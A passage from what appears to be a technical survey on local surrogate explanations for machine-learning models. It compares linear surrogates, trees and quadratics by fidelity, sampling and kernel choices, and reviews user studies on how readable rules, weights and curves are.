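| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

All three surrogates are linear. On the crescents, tuning the kernel produced nearly all of the gain, but on the four real datasets, moving the sample helped much more than tuning.

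The AUC only measures ranking, so a surrogate can score 1 with slopes that are far too steep or too shallow. It is also undefined when a sphere contains only one class, as happens for inputs far from the boundary, so these averages probably describe inputs near the boundary. With boundary sampling, the surrogate describes what separates the two classes at the boundary crossing nearest x, which may differ from what changes the prediction at x itself.

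### Kernels that leave almost nothing to fit

Narrowing the neighbourhood can make LIME's linear surrogate worse, even though it should help when the black box is smooth. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest on the Wine data and found that LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero at a kernel width of 0.1. LIME had drawn its points without regard to the kernel width, so nearly all the kernel weight fell on x itself, and a single point can't determine a slope.

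s-LIME draws points at a distance from x that matches the chosen width, and it weights them equally. It adds Gaussian noise to x for tabular data, and for images it fades each segment partly towards black instead of switching it off. If the black box is smooth, the surrogate's coefficients approach the true slopes at x as the width shrinks.

The table gives the average R² at whichever width suited each method best:

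| Data and black box | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Compas, neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Compas, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, produces probabilities that are a smooth function of one weighted sum, so a linear surrogate must fit well in a small enough neighbourhood. An analyst who saw LIME's 0.42 and switched to a tree would have been replacing the linear form, which did not cause the poor fit.

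Gaudel and colleagues measured each R² on the method's own neighbourhood, so part of s-LIME's gain comes from describing a smaller region. The forests gain little because their output is flat between steps. Very close to x, s-LIME's slopes are zero, which is correct but uninformative. For such black boxes, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based surrogate.

The weighting can become extreme for images. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives the example of an image with 20 segments, using LIME's default width of 0.25 and measuring distance by the number of hidden segments. A copy with half its segments hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with one hidden segment gets about 10⁻⁷. LIME hides each segment with probability one half, so only about 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one segment hidden. The weighted squared errors therefore sum to almost zero,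 and the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero.

These numbers depend on the distance measure. With cosine distance, which some LIME implementations use, a half-hidden copy keeps a weight of about 0.25 at the same width. The analyst can check how many equally weighted points the sample is equivalent to, as with MAPLE, rather than trust a default. For weights that don't add up to 1, this effective number is (Σw)² / Σw².

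In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, even with 2,048 samples. Two runs at the default width had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.4, so they shared only about 11 of their top 20 segments. Sampling directly from the neighbourhood gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

Stable explanations can still be uninformative. GLIME-Binomial, one of the variants that Tan and colleagues tested, builds LIME's weights into the sampling probabilities. By their formula, the chance of hiding a given segment at a width of 0.25 is about one in nine million. A few hundred copies would almost certainly all be identical to the original photograph, so every run would return the same uninformative answer.

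### Too few features or too few queries

A linear surrogate that can use only some of the features may fit poorly even when the black box is perfectly linear. If ten independent features have equal effects and the surrogate can use only six, its R² can't exceed 0.6. The analyst should refit the surrogate without the limit. If R² rises sharply, a longer linear explanation may serve the reader better than a tree.

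To check whether the surrogate was fitted on enough queries, an analyst can double the sample and measure the error on new points. If the error falls, the estimates were still imprecise. If it does not change, the surrogate is limited by its model family, its features or its neighbourhood.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's results show how much these repairs matter. With LIME's usual samples, an ordinary tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on six of eight datasets. When the linear surrogate was fitted to GLIME's samples instead, it had a higher R² than that same tree on six of the eight, including 0.907 against 0.562 on Diabetes and 0.510 against 0.440 on Digits. The tree kept its lead on Iris and California Housing. A change of sampler can therefore be enough to reverse the ranking, but the reversal doesn't show that linear surrogates are better, because the tree was not fitted to GLIME's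 samples.

### Comparing families on the same points

With a sound linear baseline, the analyst can test whether another family improves on it:

1. Choose the neighbourhood from the reader's question, and keep it the same for every family.
2. Draw one set of points, query the black box, and fit every surrogate to those points with the same weights. Use only these points to choose penalties, depths and numbers of terms.
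3. Draw fresh points from the same neighbourhood and compute each surrogate's RMSE and R² on them. Include the constant explanation f(x) as a baseline.
4. Repeat with new draws for the same input, and record how much the coefficients, thresholds and top features change.
5. Repeat for many inputs, comparing the surrogates input by input, and then at a narrower and a wider neighbourhood.

If one method spends extra queries on finding its sample, as boundary sampling does, they count towards its budget.

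Fresh points are essential for comparing surrogates because a family that contains all the linear surrogates has an advantage on the points used for fitting. Every linear surrogate is also a quadratic whose squared and product terms have coefficients of zero, so under unpenalised least squares the best quadratic never has a higher error on the fitting sample than the best linear surrogate. A linear model tree has the same advantage, since a tree with no splits is a linear regression. A tree with constant leaves doesn't contain the linear family, so it can have a higher error than the linear surrogate even on the points used to fit it.

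#### A quadratic with 66 coefficients

Suppose a black box has ten features and a linear surrogate can reproduce 70% of the variance in its output. Adding squares and products captures another 10%. Neither surrogate can reproduce the remaining 20%, which might consist of a forest's many small steps. The linear surrogate has 11 coefficients and the full quadratic has 66.

Treat whatever a surrogate can't express as random noise with variance v. With p coefficients and n equally weighted points, the average squared error on the fitted points is v(1 − p/n). On fresh points it is at least v(n + 1)/(n + 1 − p). This gives roughly the following:

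| Points | Surrogate | R² on the fitted points | R² on fresh points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Linear | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 100 | Quadratic | 0.93 | 0.42 at best |
| 5,000 | Linear | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | Quadratic | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 100 points, the quadratic surrogate scores far better than the linear one on its own sample but clearly worse on fresh points. With 5,000 points, its scores on the two sets agree, and its ten-point gain over the linear surrogate is real. It needs at least about 175 points to overtake the linear surrogate on fresh points. The relevant count is the effective sample size, so 5,000 queries under a narrow kernel can still leave the analyst in the top half of the table.

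The coefficients also become less reliable. Suppose the curved 10% comes equally from all 55 squares and products. After scaling each column to variance one, each of those coefficients has a true size of about 0.04. With 100 points, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.08 between runs. The largest estimated interaction in any one run would be mostly due to chance, and another run would probably pick out a different pair of features. With 5,000 points, the standard deviation falls to about 0.006.

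A ridge or lasso penalty reduces this variation by shrinking the estimates, but it adds some bias. Trees vary differently, because a small change in the sample can move a threshold or replace the first split, which changes everything below it.

#### Recent comparisons with a fixed sampler

Shrestha and colleagues come closest to this procedure. They used the same sampler for their spline surrogate and LEMON's linear one, and scored both on newly generated points, so the splines' lower RMSE is unlikely to result from testing on the points used for fitting. They also report statistically significant improvements for every dataset and classifier, using one-tailed paired tests across the explained inputs.

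But they don't give the number of points used for fitting, so an analyst can't use the result to work out how many queries she needs before splines are worth using. The Breast Cancer case in which the splines did worse than LEMON suggests the number may be large when there are many features.

In 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared linear, ordinary-tree and neural-tree surrogates in the same LIME pipeline. They describe computing R² on the samples generated around each input and mention no separate test sample, so the neural tree's higher R² may partly reflect overfitting. The ordinary tree scored lower than the linear surrogate on Diabetes and Ames Housing. That result is more convincing, because scoring on the points used for fitting should have inflated the tree's R².

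Some of the gaps are also small compared with the standard deviations. On Wine, the three R² values are within 0.2 of one another, and their standard deviations are between 0.13 and 0.18.

Their results again show that a stable explanation can fit poorly, so stability should be reported alongside fidelity. DLIME, which fits a linear model to the training data in x's cluster, uses no random sampling and scored a perfect 1.000 for stability on all eight datasets. But its R² on California Housing was 0.260, below even LIME's 0.297.

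### The LMTE experiments

In 2020, Lahiri and Edakunni tested the surrogate separately from the sampler in LMTE, which fits a linear model tree to synthetic neighbours from the generative network CTGAN. In their first two comparisons, they explained a random forest's predictions for 25 inputs from each of seven datasets, using 500 synthetic points per input. The linear model trees had a maximum depth of four for classification and two for regression.

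#### Both surrogates on LIME's points

They first fitted LIME's linear model, the kind of decision tree that LORE uses, and a linear model tree to the points LIME had generated. For classification, the score is the share of points on which the surrogate and the black box give the same label. For regression, it is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the black box's outputs. Lower is better, and a surrogate that always predicts the mean of those outputs scores 1.

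| Dataset | LIME's linear model | Decision tree | Linear model tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (labels) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer (labels) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Banknotes (labels) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pima diabetes (labels) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Forest fires (error) | 0.83 | – | 0.56 |
| Abalone (error) | 0.46 | – | 0.33 |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 0.58 | – | 0.40 |

The linear model tree beats the linear model throughout, but it only beats the plain decision tree on Heart.

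Each surrogate was scored on the same points it was fitted to, so some of this advantage was guaranteed. On Abalone, which has eight features, a tree with a regression in each of its four leaves has 36 coefficients, while a single regression has nine. If the extra 27 fitted only noise, they would lower the squared error on 500 points by about 5%, and the search for good splits would lower it further. The reported squared error falls by about half, so most of the gain is probably real.

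Two details make its size uncertain. LIME gave nearby points more weight when fitting, while the score appears to count all points equally, which favours a tree fitted without weights. The share of matching labels also needs a baseline. If 89% of the points around a Heart patient belonged to one class, a surrogate that always predicted that class would equal LIME's score.

#### Each surrogate on the other's points

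Lahiri and Edakunni then fitted LIME's linear model to LIME's points and the linear model tree to CTGAN's, and tested each on both sets.

| Dataset | Linear model: own points | Linear model: CTGAN's points | Tree: own points | Tree: LIME's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (labels) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Breast cancer (labels) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Banknotes (labels) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
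| Pima diabetes (labels) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Forest fires (error) | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.55 | 14.29 |
| Abalone (error) | 0.46 | 1.71 | 0.42 | 1.70 |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

The tree predicts poorly away from where it was fitted. Its error is above 1 on all three regression datasets, so predicting the average output would have been better. The linear model also does worse there on most datasets, though it improves on the banknote dataset.

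Lahiri and Edakunni conclude that CTGAN represents the neighbourhood better. They argue that LIME's points contain noise that a tree fitted to a clean neighbourhood should not be expected to match. This argument has some merit, because LIME samples features independently and can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

The rival explanation is that the tree does not extrapolate. CTGAN learned from the 20 training examples nearest to x, so its points should form a much tighter cloud than LIME's. The tree was therefore fitted on a small region and tested on a large one, while the reverse was true for the linear model.

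The forest fire result favours the rival explanation. The root-mean-square distance of the black box's outputs from their mean is, by definition, one standard deviation. An error of 14.29 standard deviations is therefore possible only if the surrogate tree's predictions lie more than 13 standard deviations from that mean by the same measure. A random forest can't predict outside the range of its training outcomes, even for odd combinations of features, but the regression line in a leaf of the surrogate tree has no such limit.

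On Abalone, the scaling of the scores hides some of the difference between the two methods, which seem to fail equally at 1.70 and 1.71. If the black box's outputs varied four times as much over LIME's points as over CTGAN's, the linear model's error, in units of the larger spread, would barely change, from 0.46 on LIME's points to 0.43 on CTGAN's. The tree's error would rise from about 0.1 on CTGAN's points to 1.70 on LIME's.

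The tree was fitted to both sets of points, but the linear model only to LIME's. Fitting a linear model to CTGAN's points as well would have helped to decide between the two readings. If that model had also failed on LIME's points, the narrow sample would be the likely cause. If it had still fitted them well, the problem would be the tree. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to use a linear model tree only within the region that its fitting points cover.

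#### Complete systems and their rules

Lahiri and Edakunni also compared LIME, LORE and LMTE as complete systems, each with its own sampler, on the German credit, Compas and Adult income datasets. LORE matched 99% of the black box's labels on all three, LMTE 95% to 97%, and LIME 87% to 88%. The plain tree (LORE) scored higher than the linear model tree (LMTE), although it had never done so when both used the same points. The most likely reason is that LORE's neighbourhoods were easier to fit, so end-to-end scores are weak evidence about how well a surrogate family fits.

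They also measured the coverage and precision of the rules in the explanations. Coverage is the share of data points that satisfy the rule, and precision is the share of those points where the explanation's label matches the black box's. The comparison included Anchors, which searches for a short rule under which the black box nearly always makes the same decision.

| Dataset | Anchors: coverage / precision | LORE: coverage / precision | LMTE: coverage / precision |
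|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.20 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.075 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Compas | 0.025 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.76 |

LMTE's rules cover far more points than those of Anchors, but with lower precision. LMTE's test was also easier, because the regression in its leaf can predict different classes for different points, while the other two methods must give every covered point the class of x. Even so, its agreement with the black box drops from at least 95% on its own synthetic neighbours to between 76% and 80% on the data points that satisfy its rule. A rule such as "more than 3.5 accounts opened and utilisation at most 81.4" doesn't limit the other features, so it covers many points unlike the ones used for fitting and isn't a reliable guide to where the coefficients apply.

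LORE's precision of 0.13 on Compas is strange, because if the black box made a yes/no decision, reversing every prediction would raise the precision to 0.87. The low score may reflect an error in the setup, and it is a poor basis for judging LORE.

In a last test, Lahiri and Edakunni checked whether the explanations name the right features. They explained a shallow decision tree, so they knew which features the model had used for each input. The top half of LMTE's features included 75% of them on breast cancer, 82% on Heart and 82% on Pima, compared with 72%, 81% and 98% for LIME. LIME was much better at finding the relevant features on Pima, even though the linear model tree had matched the random forest's labels more closely on that dataset, so a closer fit doesn't guarantee a better feature ranking.

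### Trading complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) varies the size of the neighbourhood and examines how the surrogate changes. It treats the radius of a sphere around x as the explanation's coverage, whereas a rule's coverage is the share of data points it applies to. A surrogate can then improve by becoming simpler, matching the black box more closely, or covering a larger region, but improving one of these usually worsens another.

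Their experiments use small datasets and show the pattern in plots. For a neural network on the half-moons data, a logistic surrogate gave one feature a positive coefficient in the widest sphere and a negative one in narrower spheres. The surrogate's fidelity rose as the sphere shrank, and then both the fidelity and the coefficients nearly stopped changing. On a dataset of concentric circles, unrestricted trees became simpler as the sphere shrank. On the Diabetes data, a lasso surrogate reached the same accuracy with fewer features in a smaller sphere.

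They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new draw of 200 points. This separates two reasons why a coefficient might differ between explanations. If it varies among the 500 fits at one radius, the sample is too small. If its average changes with the radius, the black box behaves differently at different scales. The reader should know about both kinds of variation.

The running example puts numbers on the exchange. For f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ at the origin, suppose the reader requires an R² of at least 0.9. The formulas from earlier sections give the widest neighbourhood in which each surrogate meets that requirement:

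| Surrogate | Fitted numbers | Largest s with R² ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 0.14 |
| Linear and squares | 5 | 0.17 |
| Linear and product | 4 | 0.27 |
| Linear model tree, one split | 7 | 0.30 |
| Full quadratic | 6 | No limit |

Adding one coefficient for the product term nearly doubles the width, while adding two for the squared terms widens it by only a quarter. The linear model tree uses more parameters than the full quadratic and covers less, though this order would change for a black box with a threshold.

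Whether to fix the explanation's complexity or its coverage depends on who will use it. Someone who can take in only four features should fix the complexity and ask how wide a neighbourhood a four-feature explanation can fit well. An auditor who needs to know about every applicant within a certain range should fix the coverage and accept whatever complexity the fit requires. Either way, the analyst can plot each surrogate family's error on fresh points against the width of the neighbourhood. Testing at a single width can mislead. MAPLE, for example, fit better than LIME in a narrower neighbourhood but worse on several datasets in a wider one.

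For classifiers, the plot should not rely on the share of matching labels alone. In a sphere that doesn't reach the decision boundary, a surrogate that always predicts x's class scores 100%, so fidelity seems to rise as the sphere shrinks even if the surrogate has learned nothing. In several of their plots, Poyiadzi and colleagues report the share of matches separately for each class, which exposes such a surrogate once the sphere contains both classes. Where the black box returns probabilities, the RMSE on those probabilities is even more informative.

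## How much harder the richer explanations are to read

A surrogate can have the lowest RMSE and still be useless to the person who receives it. That person may want to predict what the black box would output if a feature changed, identify the features that mattered, or find a change that would alter the outcome. For example, a loan officer checking whether a refusal makes sense needs to know which features mattered, while the applicant needs to know what change would reverse the refusal. Each surrogate family makes some of these tasks easy and others hard.

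### What the reader has to take in

The table shows the number of items a reader sees in each surrogate's explanation of the running example, f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, at the origin with s = 0.5. The last column gives each surrogate's prediction for the input (0.4, 0.6), where the black box outputs 1.24.

| Surrogate | Whole explanation | Needed for one input | Prediction at (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
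| Linear | 3 numbers | 3 numbers | 0.65 |
| Linear and product | 4 numbers | 4 numbers | 1.13 |
| Full quadratic | 6 numbers | 6 numbers | 1.24 |
| Additive | 2 curves | 1 height on each curve | 0.76 |
| Tree with four leaves | 3 thresholds, 4 values | 2 thresholds, 1 value | 1.64 |
| One split, linear leaves | 1 threshold, 6 coefficients | 1 threshold, 3 coefficients | 1.19 |

These counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The four-leaf tree contains seven numbers, but to look up one input the reader only answers two yes/no questions and reads off a value. The quadratic has six coefficients, but three are zero here, so it reduces to x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, which is not much longer than the linear surrogate's 0.25 + x₁. It is still much harder to use, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

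To predict how a changed input would affect the output, the reader of a linear surrogate multiplies each feature's change by its weight and adds up the results. With an additive surrogate, she reads each feature's effect off a curve and adds those up instead. If there is a product term, she has to consider two features at once. A prediction is easiest to look up in a tree with constant leaves, but every input in a leaf gets the same prediction, so the tree doesn't show the effect of a small change. Linear leaves do show it, but she has to notice when a change crosses the threshold into another leaf.

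A linear surrogate's weights make it easy to rank the features by importance if their scales are comparable. In this example the ranking is wrong, since x₂ gets a weight of zero. The height range of each curve gives a similar ranking for an additive surrogate, and a tree's path lists the features it tested. If the tree has linear leaves, the reader has to combine the path's rule with the leaf's coefficients. The quadratic has no single number for x₂, which appears in two terms. The analyst could report how much R² falls without each feature's terms, but the falls of 0.80 for x₁ and 0.60 for x₂ add up to more than 1 because the product term counts towards both.

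**Finding a change.** Suppose the reader wants to raise the output from 0 to 1.

- The linear surrogate starts at 0.25, so it suggests raising x₁ by 0.75. The black box would then output 0.75.
- The additive curves suggest moving either x₁ or x₂ to 1, and both suggestions are correct.
- The quadratic leaves the reader with an equation to solve. Its many solutions include raising both features to about 0.43, a smaller change than moving either one to 1. The additive curves predict only 0.62 for that input.
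- The tree has one leaf with a value above 1, and an input just above x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5 reaches it. This is the easiest answer to find, but the black box outputs only about 0.25 there.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Narayanan and colleagues, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), varied the complexity of decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. According to *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, the study had 600 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed participants, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them far more than repeated variables did.

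Lage and colleagues continued this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Participants predicted a system's output, checked a suggested output, or judged whether a change to the input would affect the output. In all three tasks, new concepts again hurt performance more than repeated variables did.

Participants in these experiments read whole rule sets rather than local surrogates, and none of the rules contained a regression. Still, a product term resembles a new concept, because the reader has to work out x₁x₂ before interpreting its coefficient. A tree path that tests the same feature twice is closer to a repeated variable. If the analogy holds, counting an interaction as one coefficient understates how much harder it makes the explanation to read.

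The format of an explanation matters as well as its size. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked inexperienced users to solve problems with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions involve weighted sums of features. Users were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. All of these were global classifiers, so participants read a whole model rather than an explanation of one prediction.

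The format that works best has varied with the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues in which trees were better than hierarchical tables for working out what an investment strategy would do. In a similar experiment, structured text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that led to a given action. That task is similar to finding a change that would alter an outcome, so an applicant may find a tree surrogate more useful as a list of rules than as a diagram.

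Evidence on whether larger models are harder to understand is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them. But when Allahyari and Lavesson asked people to rate how interpretable various models were, larger models could score higher. The review explains the conflict by noting that these ratings also reflect what people already know about the subject. For example, a doctor may easily understand a two-condition rule for flu but find it implausible because it leaves out fever.

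An explanation can also be long because its form doesn't suit the black box. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) notes that rule-based explainers give overcomplicated explanations of linear boundaries, since a tree has to approximate a diagonal line with a staircase of conditions.

### How hard curves are to read

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much mental effort people associate with the curves of additive models. They chose 144 plots from three types of additive model fitted to 20 real datasets. Their 57 participants rated the plots from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high effort), and each plot received at least 12 ratings.

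The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve switches between rising and falling. Its logarithm explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings:

predicted effort = 1.72 + 1.38 · ln(1 + kinks).

The formula gives 1.7 for the straight line of x₁ in the running example, 2.7 for the parabola of x₂, and 7.1 for a jagged curve with 50 kinks. The MARS curve for age rises at two different rates and then flattens out, but it has no kinks by this definition, so its difficulty score is no higher than a straight line's.

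The 86.4% figure applies to ratings averaged over a dozen or more people, and the formula would predict one person's rating less well. When participants chose the harder of two plots, they picked the one with more kinks in 75% of 456 choices and the one with fewer in 16%. In the rest, both plots had the same number of kinks.

Kruschel and colleagues also report, from a preliminary analysis, that more participants made errors when reading values from plots with higher predicted effort, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than taste.

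These plots came from global models and had no feature names or other context. Participants also needed a perfect score on a test of reading line graphs, which excluded 26 of the 83 people recruited. A typical customer or patient would probably find the same curves harder to read. Participants also did not have to combine several curves, as they would if they used an additive surrogate to predict the output for a changed input.

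### Weights, rules and counterfactuals in local explanations

The most direct comparison of linear weights with rules comes from an online experiment with 280 participants. Half judged people's risk of obesity and half judged defendants' risk of reoffending, with the help of a neural network's prediction. On each topic, a control group of 20 saw only the prediction. Six other groups of 20 each saw the prediction and one type of explanation (LIME's weights, a rule from Anchors, or a counterfactual), as either a chart or text. Participants then picked the features they thought the network had used.

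On the obesity task, the median share of features picked by participants that matched the explanation was 0.9 for rules and above 0.5 for LIME's weights. For counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than in the control group. The type of explanation significantly affected this share in both topics, but did not significantly affect participants' self-rated understanding of the system in the final questionnaire.

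Rules had an advantage in this test. A rule names only a few features, whereas the LIME display covered every feature, grouping the least important into a single bar, so participants had to decide which ones were important. The measure also compares the features participants picked with the explanation rather than the network, so a short rule that misdescribed the network could have scored just as well.

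*Evaluating XAI* compares rule-based explanations with ones that cite similar past cases. The rules helped participants identify the factor behind a system's advice, but neither kind of explanation taught them to predict what the system would do.

Explanations of the same form can also differ in how well people can use them. LIME and SHAP (the method behind KernelSHAP) both give one signed number per feature, yet participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) predicted a model's decisions better with LIME. This may be partly because a LIME weight describes what happens when a feature changes, while a Shapley value gives the feature's share of one prediction.

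In a more recent experiment on loan decisions, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who saw counterfactuals also reported understanding the explanations less well than those who saw feature-based ones (p = 0.015). Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they gave no reasoning. A tree path has the same weakness, since it gives the conditions and the result but not how much each condition contributed.

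### The LIMEtree pilot study

Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree, which fits one regression tree to several classes at once, in a user study with eight participants. Six had a background in machine learning, and three were familiar with explainability methods.

Each participant saw a picture divided into three segments, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. The explanations covered six classes, the black box's two most relevant for each object. LIME explained each class separately, and LIMEtree covered all six in one tree. After a short tutorial on reading the tree, participants saw the two methods in random order, without their names. They then answered six questions per method about whether the presence of one object lowered, raised or did not change the black box's confidence in another.

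Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but all of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use and LIMEtree difficult or very difficult. They had answered similar questions by intuition before seeing any explanation. Those answers overlapped very little with their later ones, so they seem to have used the explanations.

With eight people answering six questions, there are only 48 answers per method. The gain is 1.5 questions per person if "25% more" means percentage points, or at most 1.2 if it means a quarter more correct answers than with LIME. Sokol and Flach don't report accuracy for each method, a significance test or a breakdown by question. All the questions were about the direction of a change, not its size or how to alter the prediction.

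They suggest that participants misinterpreted LIME's explanations and were overconfident. The study can't establish this, because participants rated ease of use, not confidence in their answers. If the correct answers depended on the black box's behaviour, as the questions imply, participants could also have read LIME's explanations correctly and still answered wrongly because the linear surrogate was inaccurate. Asking participants what the explanation itself predicted would have distinguished misreading from poor surrogate fidelity.

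The picture was also unusually simple, with only three segments. A tree for it has at most eight leaves. With six classes, those leaves would hold up to 48 probabilities, compared with 18 weights in LIME's six explanations. A tree for 12 segments could be far larger, and the result doesn't show that people would still answer more questions correctly with it.

### Readable but wrong, or accurate but unusable

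One position is that an inaccurate explanation is worse when it is easy to read, because people believe it and act on it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) supports this. Participants saw several kinds of explanation of a logistic regression and a decision tree, including feature importance and counterfactuals. When an explanation was easy to understand, they tended to draw conclusions it didn't support and to be overconfident in them. Readers could easily draw such a conclusion from a weight of zero on x₂.

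Readers' trust can also rise simply because they feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to explanation charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Most of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Both measures were self-reported, so readers might have trusted a fluent description of a bad surrogate just as much.

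The opposing position is that an explanation nobody can use explains nothing, however well it fits. A complete LIMEtree surrogate with thousands of leaves is hardly easier to understand than the black box. Linear explanations can also be too long to use, as with the 81 features MAPLE used on the superconductor data.

The two positions are easier to compare using the reader's final error, the difference between her prediction and the black box's output. This is the sum of the surrogate's error and her own error in reading the surrogate. If her reading errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the surrogate's errors, her mean squared error is the sum of the two mean squared errors.

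In the running example with s = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.375 for the linear surrogate and 0.106 for the tree with a single split and linear leaves. A reader who makes no mistakes with the linear surrogate is still better off with the tree unless her typical mistake in reading it exceeds √(0.375 − 0.106) = 0.52, which is large compared with the output's standard deviation of 0.79. At s = 0.1, the linear surrogate's typical error is only 0.024, so a typical reading mistake above 0.024 would make her worse off with even the exact quadratic than with the linear surrogate.

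So a richer surrogate is worth some extra reading difficulty in a wide neighbourhood, where the linear one is badly wrong, but it rarely is in a narrow one. An analyst can measure the final error by giving people changed inputs, asking what the black box would output, and comparing their answers with its real outputs. The same approach works for the other tasks. For example, if people propose a change to the input, the analyst can run it through the black box and see whether the outcome changes.

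### Shorter displays and what they hide

If the explanation shows only the active path, the four-leaf tree reduces at the origin to "x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −0.5, so about −0.34". *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones failed. A path written out in full is a separate if-then rule. But it hides the neighbouring leaf, which readers need if they are looking for a change that would alter the prediction. With linear leaves, the active path at the origin gives x₁ a slope of 0.20 and hides the slope of 1.80 that applies as soon as x₂ rises above 0. Adding the nearest neighbouring leaf restores this information and takes one more line.

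**Showing only the strongest interaction.** Keeping only the product term in the running example gives an R² of 0.80 at s = 0.5, but this hides the bend, so a reader would think x₂ has no effect when x₁ is zero. If a black box relies on many weak interactions, the strongest one may be only a small part of the total. The analyst should report how much R² the omitted terms would add.

A small table can make the interaction itself easier to read. These are the black box's own outputs:

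| | x₁ = −0.5 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| x₂ = 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x₂ = −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The table has nine numbers where the quadratic has six, but the reader can see without calculating anything that x₁ has a strong effect in the top row and none in the bottom one. The table doesn't show what happens between the chosen values, including the exact position of a threshold, and it covers only two features. Ten features would produce 45 such tables, so the analyst still needs a surrogate to choose which one to show.

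One option is to give a linear summary with a warning. A general warning such as "this explanation is approximate" leaves readers to guess what is missing, and people are prone to guess wrong. A specific one would be better, such as "Each unit of x₁ adds 1 on average, but between 0 and 2 depending on x₂. The zero for x₂ is an average of rises and falls." Readers would then know that the effects exist, but not their shape. User tests would be needed to find out whether readers take such a warning into account.

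Smoothing a curve from 50 kinks to 4 lowers the predicted effort from 7.1 to 3.9 under Kruschel and colleagues' formula. But if the black box is a forest, some of the kinks may be real, and smoothing can blur a threshold the reader needs to know about.

In an earlier version of the LIMEtree paper, Sokol and Flach found that a tree's importance scores were not enough to show which class each image segment supported. They had to inspect the tree as well, which they write can't be expected of a lay reader. Instead, they propose letting readers zoom in on one branch, switch segments on and off, or ask what-if questions such as "What if the ball was not there?" The system can send such a question straight to the black box, which avoids any surrogate error. But readers only learn about the changes they think to ask about, and might never try changing two features together.

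An analyst can change the layout of an explanation without leaving anything out. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) examines how the visual design of a rule set affects understanding when the rules stay the same. For a tree surrogate, the analyst could line up the conditions on each feature in a column so that the reader can compare two leaves quickly.
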